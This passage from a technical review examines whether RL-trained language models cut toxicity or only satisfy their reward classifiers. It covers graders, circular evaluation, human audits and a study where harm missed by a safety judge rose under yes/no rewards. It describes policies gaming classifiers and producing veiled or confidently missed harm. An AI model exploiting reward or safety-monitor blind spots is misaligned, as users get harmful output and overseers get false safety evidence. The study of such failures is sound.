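For the same reason, the comparison with GPT-2 provides little evidence about toxic text that Perspective misses. If 1% of Quark's outputs were veiled insults that Perspective scored low, a sample of 200 would contain about two, too few to notice next to the difference between 21% and 7%. The comparison was still the most direct test of a trained policy in these experiments, because it didn't depend on a classifier.

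### Grading with a different classifier

Faal and colleagues built a reward model meant to be less biased against comments about minorities. They trained one BERT model on six tasks using the Civil Comments data. It learned to detect toxicity, to distinguish kinds such as threats and insults, and to recognise which gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation a comment mentions. The five extra tasks raised its F1 for toxicity from 0.77 to 0.89. They tested it only on clear cases from familiar data, leaving out every comment that some raters, but fewer than half, had called toxic. The overall F1 doesn't show whether the model raised fewer false alarms on identity terms.

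The experiment used the reward model to train the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and scored the trained model's outputs with Perspective. The test used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 20 continuations for each. On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.64 to 0.17 and the probability of toxicity from 0.70 to 0.04. On non-toxic prompts, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.23 to 0.005.

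Errors that only the BERT model makes can't explain these results, because Perspective would still have given a high score to a toxic text that only BERT wrongly scored as non-toxic. The experiment therefore partly tests whether a reward classifier stays accurate on the policy's own outputs. It can't detect errors that both classifiers make, and there may be many of these, because Jigsaw developed Perspective and also released the BERT model's training data.

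Faal and colleagues used BOLD, a set of openings from Wikipedia sentences about people and religions, to test how the policy treats different groups. The probability of toxicity fell from 0.45 to 0.02 for African Americans, from 0.37 to 0.03 for Asian Americans and from 0.45 to 0.02 for religions. Perplexity changed little or fell for most groups, but rose from 71 to 95 on the religious prompts. Faal and colleagues did not train a second policy against an ordinary classifier, so these results don't show that the special reward model helped. The policy could also have achieved low toxicity scores by changing the subject when a prompt mentioned a minority, as other detoxified models tended to do in Xu and colleagues' study.

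Hugging Face used the raw "neutral" logit of a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier as the reward. They trained on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with toxicity scores above 0.3, because milder prompts rarely lead to toxic output that the policy could learn to avoid. Even so, they saw little improvement during training. Before training, the same classifier had given four models average toxicity scores of only 0.008 to 0.020 on a subset of the dataset.

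They then tested the policies on toxic texts from another dataset, Wiki-Toxic, with 400 samples for each model.

| Policy | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 |

The scores varied widely within each sample, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.32. The drop for GPT-Neo 2.7B is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop for GPT-J is smaller than its standard error and may not be an improvement. Hugging Face does not name the classifier that produced these scores or report any measure of fluency. Like Quark's WritingPrompts test, this test shows that a change in the policy can carry over to unfamiliar prompts, but not whether the reward classifier scored the outputs correctly.

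Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Dr. Post-Training*, using GPT-Neo 2.7B and a separate grader. They compared standard PPO with methods that discard training samples expected to hinder progress. The best of these reached PPO's step-80 reward about five times sooner than PPO did. The two best methods, which choose samples afresh in every small batch, ended with toxicity scores about a tenth of PPO's on the separate grader.

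This is some of the best evidence that higher reward can mean less toxicity. If the faster methods had mainly found errors specific to the RoBERTa classifier, the separate grader's scores should have stopped improving while the reward kept rising. The main grader is an odd choice because its name, "da-electra-hatespeech-detection", begins with the language code for Danish, and the policy writes English. But Hu and colleagues also found that the faster methods had an advantage with three other toxicity classifiers.

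They aimed to compare training algorithms, as did Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *RL-IF*, who report faster training and better final results than PPO on a similar task. Such comparisons count a lower toxicity score as success, and whether people would also judge the text less toxic is secondary.

### Rewriting toxic sentences

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to rewrite toxic sentences instead of continuing a prompt. They trained the models first on a small number of human rewrites and then with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy generates several answers to the same input, here four. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so GRPO doesn't need the value model that PPO uses.

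The reward was a weighted sum, $5\,(1-T(y))+S(x,y)$, in which a BERT classifier supplied the toxicity score $T$ and another model measured the similarity $S$ between the original sentence $x$ and the rewrite $y$. The similarity term prevents a policy from succeeding by answering everything with the same polite phrase.

A different classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw data, was used to score the rewrites of 671 test sentences by the share it classified as non-toxic. The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning scored 96.0%, compared with 86.1% when the same model was trained only to imitate human rewrites, using the full set of examples. The human rewrites scored 95.5%. A score above that may reflect the classifier's quirks more than better rewriting, since it labelled as toxic 4.5% of the rewrites that people had written to be non-toxic.

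On another dataset, whose sentences contain web addresses, usernames and emoji, the pass rate was only 71.0%, still above the 64.5% from imitation alone. The policy faced unfamiliar toxic content written by people, but this does not quite test whether the reward classifier recognises such content, because the classifier never had to score the original sentences. Yu and colleagues also report that their models handle implicit toxicity poorly, which they attribute to a lack of examples in the training data.

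Their results may also show a limit of the reward classifier. Raising the weight on non-toxicity from 1 to 5 increased the pass rate from 92.9% to 96.0%, but at a weight of 7 it was 95.2%. They suggest that the reward classifier missed subtle toxicity that the grader detected, so giving its score more weight could not remove the toxicity that remained. That is plausible, but the decline is only five sentences out of 671 and could easily be chance.

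GRPO's scaling could make small classifier errors more important. If the reward were just $1-T(y)$, four rewrites with rewards of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 would get the same advantages (−1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4) as four with rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The policy would learn as strongly from trivial differences between apparently harmless texts as from the difference between an insult and a polite sentence. Quark's sorting has a similar effect, because it uses only the order of the scores. As the earlier worked example showed, it is errors among texts with low toxicity scores that help missed toxic text spread. In Yu and colleagues' reward, differences in similarity would often outweigh such small differences in toxicity.

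### What keeps the text fluent

Most of these policies stayed fluent, but not because of the reward, since toxicity classifiers are not trained to penalise disfluent text. When Faal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, their policy ended sentences by repeating the same fragment, such as "prec prec prec".

Quark depends less on the penalty. Without it, perplexity on the validation prompts was 13.3 instead of 12.7, and toxicity was almost the same. Quark probably needs it less because it trains on all five groups of continuations and so keeps learning from ordinary text. When Lu and colleagues trained on the least toxic group alone, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.194 to 0.115, the lowest of any variant in that comparison. But perplexity rose to 21.9, and the share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.79 to 0.43.

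With the standard settings, Quark's perplexity on the test set was 12.5, close to GPT-2's 11.3, and PPO's was 14.3. Low perplexity can be misleading, because dull or repetitive text is easy to predict, but raters also preferred Quark's text to GPT-2's for fluency, by 26% to 19%, and for staying on topic, by 22% to 14%. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, however, an automatic grammar check accepted fewer of the Llama model's rewrites after reinforcement learning (88%) than after imitation alone (93%), though it also accepted only 88% of the human rewrites.

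A policy can write fluent text and still be far from the reference model. Faal and colleagues' algorithm adjusts $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near 18 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If that figure applies to a whole continuation, the policy has a lot of freedom. For example, its divergence would be 18 nats if it wrote only texts from a set that the reference model produces once in 66 million attempts. The penalty can therefore prevent gibberish and still let the policy specialise in rare kinds of text that the classifier misjudges.

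### What the experiments leave untested

| Study | Policy | Reward classifier | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-2 large | Perspective | Perspective; people compared pairs |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 large | Perspective | Perspective |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 large, Llama 2 7B | Perspective and a critic model | Perspective |
| Faal and colleagues | GPT-2 small | BERT trained on Civil Comments | Perspective |
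| Hugging Face | GPT-Neo, GPT-J | RoBERTa hate-speech classifier | Not named |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-Neo 2.7B | The same RoBERTa classifier | Four other classifiers |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | BERT trained on human rewrites | RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw data |

The large drops in toxicity scores are unlikely to come only from reward exploitation. Separate graders also recorded large drops, and people found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's. Most of the improvement probably comes from removing open abuse, which nearly all classifiers recognise.

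The experiments don't show whether toxic text that the classifiers miss became more common. All the toxicity results described above come from classifiers, except the comparisons of Quark's text. Those comparisons recorded which text was less toxic, but not how many low-scoring texts were toxic at all. In any of these experiments, veiled insults could have risen from 1% to 3% of a policy's outputs while its toxicity score fell. Most of the policies were also small models writing a few dozen tokens, so the results are weak evidence about long chatbot answers, which are now usually judged by guard models.

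## How can one test whether a policy became less toxic or only satisfies its classifier?

The most reliable test is to have people rate random samples of the policy's outputs from several points in training, including outputs that the classifier passes as harmless. Cheaper tests replace the people with another automatic score, but detect only the classifier's errors that the second score doesn't share.

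To see why, let $e(y)=\tau(y)-T(y)$ again be the reward classifier's error on a text, which is close to 1 for a miss. Suppose a second classifier, the *grader*, gives the same text a score of $G(y)$ with an error of $e_G(y)=\tau(y)-G(y)$. Averaged over the outputs of a policy $\pi$, the gap between the two scores is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G-T]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e_G]$$

Anyone can compute the left side without human labels. The goal is to measure the first term on the right, the reward classifier's average error on the policy's outputs. The gap equals this error if the grader is perfect, but it is zero if the grader makes the same errors as the reward classifier, however toxic the outputs are.

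### New prompts, same classifier

The weakest test uses the reward classifier to score the policy's outputs on new prompts, as *Quark* does with WritingPrompts. Here $G$ is $T$, so the gap is zero by construction. The test can detect a policy that became less toxic only on its training prompts, but it can't detect toxic outputs that the classifier misses.

Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimised model also does well on new examples when the reward model scores them, but the quality people care about gets worse. Testing on new prompts, the standard check for overfitting, therefore doesn't detect over-optimisation if the same reward model scores the outputs.

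### Two classifiers from one dataset

A slightly stronger test is to train two reward models on separate halves of the same data, use only one to train the policy, and score the policy with both. Lambert describes how Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 with 52-billion-parameter models trained on human preferences between chatbot answers. The two scores agreed early in the policy's training, but later the model used as the reward gave higher scores than the other.

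The same could be done with toxicity. A developer would split the Civil Comments data, train one classifier on each half and reward the policy with the first. Each classifier's error has a part $s$ that both share and a part that comes from its own half of the comments, $u$ for the reward classifier and $u'$ for the other. The shared part cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G-T]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u']$$

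A large gap is therefore evidence that the policy exploits chance patterns in the sample. If a hostile phrase happened to occur only in harmless comments in the first half, the policy might learn to use it, and the second classifier would probably score it as toxic. But both halves come from the same news sites and the same raters. If those raters tended to overlook veiled insults, both classifiers will give them low scores, and the gap will stay near zero even as the policy produces more of them. A small gap is therefore only weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting its classifier.

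### A held-out classifier

A held-out classifier trained on different data can detect some of the errors that classifiers trained on two halves of one dataset would share. However, its overall accuracy may not show how often it catches toxic text that the reward classifier misses.

In the earlier worked example at $\beta=0.02$, the reference model's output was 9% openly toxic and 1% veiled toxic, while the trained policy's was 7.6% veiled toxic and almost never openly toxic. Suppose four graders all catch the openly toxic text and raise no false alarms, but differ in how much of the veiled toxic text they catch.

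| Veiled toxic text the grader catches | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Apparent fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, like the reward classifier | 9.0% | under 0.01% | over 99% |
| 20% | 9.2% | 1.5% | 83% |
| 80% | 9.8% | 6.1% | 38% |
| All | 10.0% | 7.6% | 24% |

Judged by the grader in the second row, the policy would seem to have improved greatly, even though toxicity fell by only a quarter. That grader flags almost as much of the reference model's output as the perfect grader does, so a test before training would hardly distinguish the two. A more useful test would take texts that people label toxic but the reward classifier scores as harmless, and count how many the grader flags.

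Two classifiers trained on the same Jigsaw data are likely to do badly on that test because they learned from the same comments and rater labels, and may differ only in architecture and random starting weights. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most used open alternative to Perspective, inherits Jigsaw's concept of toxicity along with its data. Detoxify's documentation warns that it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. If Perspective and Detoxify both indicate that a policy has become harmless, this is much weaker evidence than the same result from two independent classifiers.

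### Circular evaluation

Hartmann and colleagues describe a practice they call circular evaluation, which has made this problem common. Researchers trained new classifiers and language models using Perspective's scores as labels, then tested them against Perspective, either directly or on benchmarks that Perspective had labelled. They also used Perspective to grade the language models built with its labels. A model that has learned Perspective's mistakes does well in such a test because the benchmark contains the same mistakes.

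The evaluation is even more circular when Perspective is the reward, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment and in *Quark*. Perspective's scores had already divided the RealToxicityPrompts prompts into toxic and non-toxic ones, and they then served as both the training reward and the measure of the result. A prompt with a veiled insult that Perspective misses counts as non-toxic, so even the choice of test prompts depends on the classifier under test.

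Faal and colleagues' experiment tests the policy only partly independently of the reward, because both its classifiers derive from Jigsaw's data. Hu and colleagues separated the two better, since their reward classifier was trained on a hate speech dataset unrelated to Jigsaw's. They checked their main grader against three other classifiers, but one was the reward classifier itself, which can't count as a check. The other two were both trained on Jigsaw's comments, so they amount to little more than one additional check, though one fairly independent of the reward.

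### A grader for the wrong language

A grader can be independent of the reward classifier and still be unsuitable. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, for example, the policy writes English, but the main grader, "da-electra-hatespeech-detection", is a Danish classifier. According to its model card, Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, the institute built it on a language model pretrained on Danish and then trained it on Danish social media posts.

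The name is also misleading because the classifier detects offensive text rather than hateful text. Alexandra Institute's *Hate Speech Detection*, part of the documentation, defines offensive text as containing profanity or insults, and hateful text as targeting a group or person with intent to harm. Even in Danish, then, the classifier's scores would be a questionable measure of politely worded hatred.

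The choice seems to go back to younesbelkada's *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* (2023), an early script for testing detoxified policies, which applies the Danish classifier to continuations of English Wikipedia comments. The dataset, the 400 samples and the 30-token continuations match those in Hugging Face's tutorial, which doesn't name its grader. The tutorial's toxicity scores therefore probably come from a classifier for Danish. Hu and colleagues say they largely followed the tutorial and earlier work based on it. Liu and colleagues used the same grader in *RL-IF*. They wanted a separate grader to guard against reward hacking, which is a good reason to have one.

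The Danish classifier's scores contain some signal. In Hu and colleagues' check, the best training methods ended far below standard PPO on the two English classifiers as well as the Danish one. Danish social media posts contain some English, including swear words, which the Danish classifier may well have learned to recognise. Its scores also separated the three faster methods, with one at about a quarter of standard PPO's toxicity and the other two at about a tenth, but under the English classifiers the three were too close to tell apart.

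Without the English classifiers, nobody could have known which of these differences to believe. A score that falls during training shows that the text has changed in some way that affects the grader. When a grader is used outside its language, the change could be in swearing, or in something unrelated to toxicity, such as punctuation or sentence length. A quick precaution is to run the grader on a few hundred English texts that people have already labelled, preferably ones similar to the policy's outputs, and compute its AUC. If toxic texts don't score clearly higher than harmless ones, the grader is no use as a check, even if it is independent of the reward classifier.

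### Graders that change

A valid grader can still give misleading results if its developer updates it between measurements. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues measured the effect of such updates to Perspective. In February 2023 they rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but the fall from 21,744 to 11,676 in its own counts is 46%.

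The average score of the prompts fell from 0.29 in 2020 to 0.19 in 2023, so a language model that wrote exactly these texts would have looked a third less toxic. A classifier update like this may explain part of the improvement over the copied GPT-2 baseline in *Quark*.

Rescoring only the outputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because the usual metrics also depend on which prompts count as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of five older language models but kept the old prompt labels, the models looked less toxic than in the original paper. When they rescored the prompts as well, measured toxicity rose again, especially for toxic prompts, probably because only the most toxic prompts still counted as toxic and these provoke the most toxic continuations.

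Updates to Perspective also changed comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had ranked 37 language models by the share of their outputs that Perspective classified as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The values changed for only 13 models, but this changed the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

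The solution is to keep every output and score the reference model's and the policy's texts together, with the same version of the grader. This will be impossible with Perspective after it shuts down on December 31. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

### What the archive can replace

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains scores, record identifiers and details of the queries, but not the texts, which users must fetch from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

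Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, or to check how much scores from Perspective's last version differ from those in older papers. But the archive only has scores for texts already in it, so researchers won't be able to get Perspective scores for the new continuations written by a policy trained in 2027. This also rules out new Perspective-based values for expected maximum toxicity, which requires fresh samples for every prompt.

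A classifier trained on the archived scores to imitate Perspective could fail on a policy's outputs, like any other classifier trained on different text, and after the shutdown nobody could check it against Perspective itself. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison. For new evaluations they prefer human labels, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights reported alongside them. They warn that OpenAI's free moderation service could repeat the problem, because its model can change while its name stays the same.

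### A gold reward model

In another kind of test, researchers treat a strong reward model's scores as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in a 2022 study that Lambert summarises. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled comparisons between texts. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its outputs with both the proxy and the gold model.

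The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With larger proxies, the fall began later and was gentler. Gao and co-authors plotted both scores against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves roughly like a distance. They found that simple formulas described the gain in gold score:

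$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\ln d)$$

*Best-of-n* means sampling $n$ outputs and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The coefficients $a$ and $a'$ describe how quickly the gold score improves at first, and $b$ and $b'$ describe how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and $d=e^{a'/b'-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The two methods aren't comparable at the same distance, because reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL for a similar result.

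Welbl and colleagues' output filter was mild on the same scale. Picking the best of $n$ samples gives a KL divergence of at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats, or 0.64 for four samples, compared with about 18 in Faal and colleagues' training. But the KL divergence alone doesn't show where the peak is, because that depends on coefficients that researchers can estimate only with the gold model.

For toxicity, a researcher could relabel the Civil Comments texts with a large guard model, train a small classifier on those labels, and use the small classifier as the reward. The guard model would then score the policy's outputs at every checkpoint. Because the guard model would label both the comments and the outputs, any gap between its scores and the small classifier's would have to come from the small classifier's errors, not from different definitions of toxicity. The researcher could see whether those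 errors grew as the policy moved away from the reference model. None of the experiments in the previous section did this.

However, the gold model is only a stand-in for people. A policy may learn to write veiled insults that the guard model also misses, and both scores would improve. The method measures how well one classifier learned another's judgements, and Lambert notes that the results may differ somewhat when the labels come from people.

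### People's ratings at several checkpoints

Human ratings of the policy's own outputs measure $\tau$ without any classifier. Raters need to score outputs from several checkpoints because toxicity can fall and then rise again, as in the worked example. If toxic output went from 10% to 1.4% and back up to 7.6% over a long training run, a developer who compared only the start and end would see an improvement but miss an earlier checkpoint that produced about a fifth as much toxic output as the final one.

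Ratings should differ between checkpoints only because the outputs differ. Each checkpoint should be given the same prompts and use the same sampling settings. Raters should see the outputs in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced them, because their standards may shift over weeks of reading abusive text. They should judge each text by itself, because the share of toxic outputs can't be calculated from pairwise comparisons like those in *Quark*.

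The question people are asked also matters. Lambert recounts how OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with nearly anything. Offline benchmarks had looked good, and users in trials had preferred the new version. Some expert testers said that it felt off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for flattery. Similarly, people who are asked which continuation they prefer may choose a fluent one and overlook a polite slur. Auditors therefore have to ask about toxicity directly, and their instructions have to cover attacks that contain no rude words.

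### How many outputs people must read

Suppose people read 300 randomly chosen outputs that the classifier passed and find no toxic ones. If 1% of all passed outputs were toxic, the chance of this would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. With 95% confidence, then, the toxic share of passed outputs is below about 1%. In general, if $n$ outputs contain no toxic text, the upper limit is roughly

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

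The limit rises to 1.6% if one of the 300 outputs is toxic and to 2.1% if two are. The formula assumes independent outputs, so each should come from a different prompt.

Even if an audit puts an upper limit of 1% on the share of unflagged outputs that are toxic, the classifier may miss more toxic texts than it flags. If a trained policy writes 10,000 outputs and the classifier flags 50, all of them toxic, up to 99 of the other 9,950 could also be toxic without contradicting the audit. If all 99 were, the classifier would have caught only about a third of the toxic texts.

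Real policies can have even lower flagged shares. Quark's policy produced at least one flagged continuation in 25 for 3.5% of prompts, which is possible even if only 0.14% of all its continuations were flagged. To show that toxic text missed by the classifier is no more common than that, people would have to read about 2,100 outputs that the classifier passed and find none that are toxic.

Comparing checkpoints can require people to read far more outputs. In the worked example, veiled toxic text grows from 1% of the output to 1.6% at $\beta=0.1$. People would have to rate about 5,600 outputs from each of the two policies to have an 80% chance of detecting this growth at the usual 5% significance level. For the growth to 7.6% at $\beta=0.02$, about 150 from each would be enough, so a modest audit can rule out a large increase but not a small one.

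At such low rates, the raters' mistakes also matter. If a rater wrongly calls 2% of harmless texts toxic, a policy with no toxic output will appear to produce 2% toxic texts. Taking the majority verdict of three raters would reduce this to 0.12% if they made mistakes independently. Their mistakes often aren't independent, because an ambiguous sentence is likely to mislead all three. Borderline texts therefore need a second look or a separate category.

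### Choosing which outputs to read

Stratified sampling uses the classifier's score to divide the outputs into groups, or strata, and draws a chosen number from each. If stratum $h$ contains a share $W_h$ of all outputs, and raters find a toxic share of $\hat p_h$ in its sample of $n_h$ texts, the estimate for the whole policy and its standard error are

$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

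Multiplying by $W_h$ is the *reweighting*. It undoes the decision to read more texts from some strata than from others. Here is an invented audit of 600 outputs:

| Classifier score | Share of all outputs | Texts read | Found toxic | Contribution to toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.5% | 100 | 40 | 0.20 points |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 4.5% | 200 | 20 | 0.45 points |
| Below 0.1 | 95% | 300 | 3 | 0.95 points |

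The estimated toxic share is 1.6%. Without reweighting, it would be 63 out of 600, or 10.5%, because the sample heavily over-represents high-scoring texts. Only 0.2 of the 1.6 percentage points come from outputs that the classifier flags at a cut-off of 0.5, so by this estimate it catches one toxic output in eight.

Even with 600 ratings, the estimate has a standard error of 0.55 points. Nearly all of that comes from the three toxic texts in the lowest stratum, each of which adds 0.32 points to the estimate. A simple random sample of 600 outputs would have had a slightly smaller standard error of 0.51 points. Rating many high-scoring texts is a good way to measure how often the texts the classifier flags are toxic, but it leaves fewer ratings for finding the toxic texts it misses.

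The standard error of the total is smallest when each $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, using rough guesses for the toxic shares. In this audit, that would mean reading 13 texts from the top stratum, 73 from the middle and 514 from the bottom, with a standard error of 0.45 points. The improvement is small because the reward classifier's score is a poor predictor of where its own misses are.

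A different classifier can help more. Suppose 1% of the passed outputs are toxic, and a second classifier flags 2% of the passed outputs, including four fifths of the toxic ones. If people read 54 of the flagged outputs and 246 of the rest, the reweighted estimate of the toxicity rate is about as precise as one from 1,000 randomly chosen outputs. An inaccurate second classifier would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, because the classifier is used only to choose which texts people read, and people still judge which are toxic.

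## Does training push the remaining harm into what the classifier misses?

In the experiment that measured this most directly, training against a safety judge usually reduced the harm the judge missed. It reduced the harm the judge detected even faster, so missed harm made up a growing share of what was left. Missed harm became more common in some runs when the researchers turned the judge's score into a yes/no verdict or used a different guard model as the reward.

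### Training against Jev

Lee and colleagues trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to stop helping with harmful requests. The reward came from Jev, a commercial judge that outputs only a probability in answer to a fixed question. Here, Jev's question was whether a response gives real help towards harming people, property or society. Its examples included weapons instructions and hateful content.

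For harmful prompts, which made up 40% of the training set, the reward was $1-p$, where $p$ was Jev's probability of harm for the response. For the other prompts, the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal, so the policy couldn't succeed by refusing everything. Training used GRPO for 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step.

Developers can set a confidence threshold for a judge like Jev and send verdicts below it to a stronger, more expensive judge. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 test items. A harmful response that Jev scores below 0.07 therefore passes without a second check, which they call a *confident miss*.

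Two graders scored the policy's responses without affecting the reward. One was Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and the other was gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Let $N$ be the number of responses to harmful prompts, $H$ the number of those that a grader calls harmful, and $M$ the number of harmful ones that Jev confidently passes. Lee and colleagues tracked two quantities:

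$$\text{share}=\frac{M}{H},\qquad \text{amount}=\frac{M}{N}=\text{share}\times\frac{H}{N}$$

The share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passes is misleading by itself because it also rises when $H$ falls. In the main Llama run, by Qwen3Guard's figures, the share rose from 14.3% in the first 50 steps to 18.1% in steps 150 to 299, but only because confident misses fell more slowly than other harmful responses. Confident misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses, a factor of 2.7, while other harmful responses fell by a factor of 3.6. Harmful responses overall fell from 10.3% to 3.0%. The higher share is therefore not evidence that the policy was moving its harmful responses to where Jev would miss them.

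The table gives the amount for five of the reward conditions, as a percentage of responses to harmful prompts. Each condition had two runs with different random seeds.

| Policy and reward | Qwen3Guard, run 1 | Qwen3Guard, run 2 | gpt-oss, run 1 | gpt-oss, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Jev's probability | 1.48 → 0.54 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 0.70 → 0.44 | 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Llama, Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 1.25 → 0.47 | 1.43 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.84 → 0.45 |
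| Qwen, Jev's probability | 1.62 → 1.19 | 1.14 → 0.45 | 0.97 → 0.56 | 1.43 → 0.45 |
| Llama, Jev's yes/no verdict | 2.41 → 3.93 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.42 → 1.98 | 1.49 → 2.16 |
| Llama, WildGuard's probability | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 | 1.18 → 1.54 |

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward, including some with a helpfulness term and some with stronger or weaker optimisation. By Qwen3Guard's count, the amount of harm that Jev misses fell in all eleven runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven, but its share of the remaining harm rose in nine. By gpt-oss's count, the amount fell in ten. A drop in the amount with a rise in the share is the "concentration without growth" described in the earlier theory.

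The early figures come from the first 50 steps, when training had already begun, so the comparison can't show what happened at the very start. The comparison also averages over 150 late steps, even though single checkpoints varied a lot. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with its own classifier for the responses, the policy in the second Llama run with Jev's probability gave harmful answers to 1.3% of requests at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300.

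### Why a yes/no reward did worse

Lee and colleagues also trained Llama with the same judge, Jev, but gave a reward of 1 if its probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 points in one run and 1.7 points in the other. Both increases were significant by Qwen3Guard's count, and gpt-oss's count rose too. A developer who checked only HarmBench would have missed this increase, because the share of requests that got a harmful answer on that benchmark fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% in both runs.

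A likely explanation is that responses with the same yes/no verdict can have different probabilities of harm. Suppose Jev gives a plain refusal a probability of 0.01 and a subtly harmful answer 0.05 (the numbers are invented). Jev misses the harm in the second response, but with a reward of $1-p$ the refusal still scores 0.04 higher, and GRPO's scaling makes even this small difference affect training. With the yes/no reward, both responses score 1, so the reward doesn't push the policy away from the harmful one. As in the earlier worked example, training reduces missed harm if the harmful responses score slightly lower than the harmless alternatives.

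The yes/no reward also gives the policy less to learn from. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a group whose rewards are all equal teaches it nothing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability that a group of $G$ responses contains both safe and unsafe ones, if each is safe with probability $q$:

$$P_{\text{mixed}}=1-q^G-(1-q)^G$$

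If each response independently has a probability $q=0.99$ of getting the more common of two rewards, a group of eight has only a 7.7% chance of containing both. In Lee and colleagues' runs with a yes/no reward, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards, compared with 70% to 75% in the main Llama runs, which used the classifier's probability as the reward.

The formula gives the same result for $q=0.01$. This case is more worrying because a policy that always answers a prompt harmfully gets no signal to stop. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with yes/no safety rewards, half the groups were entirely unsafe. On the hardest prompts, the policies stayed unsafe and their unsafe responses became more varied. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus for varied output that developers often add to GRPO. Without a safety signal, the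 bonus spreads the policy's probability over more kinds of unsafe response.

The evidence against yes/no rewards still comes from only two runs with one policy, Llama. Lee and colleagues did not try Jev's yes/no verdict on Qwen, but they did try yes/no verdicts from another judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, on both policies. By Qwen3Guard's count, the amount of confidently passed harm then rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant. With Jev's yes/no verdict on Llama, the increases by Qwen3Guard's count were significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, where the amount rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on all others. The researchers looked for this split only after seeing the results, and gpt-oss's count shows no significant change on the health prompts.

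An intermediate number of grades might be enough. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, examined what a developer can learn from a judge's verdicts during training. If a policy's scores move without crossing the cut-off, every pass/fail verdict stays the same. Cole constructed 14 such changes from a judge's scores for maths and science answers, and all were visible with three grades. But even with more grades, a policy that learns to impress the judge on every criterion at once gets the same grades as one that really improved. Lee and colleagues compared only the full probability with the yes/no verdict, so their runs don't show whether three or five grades would work as a reward.

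### WildGuard as the reward

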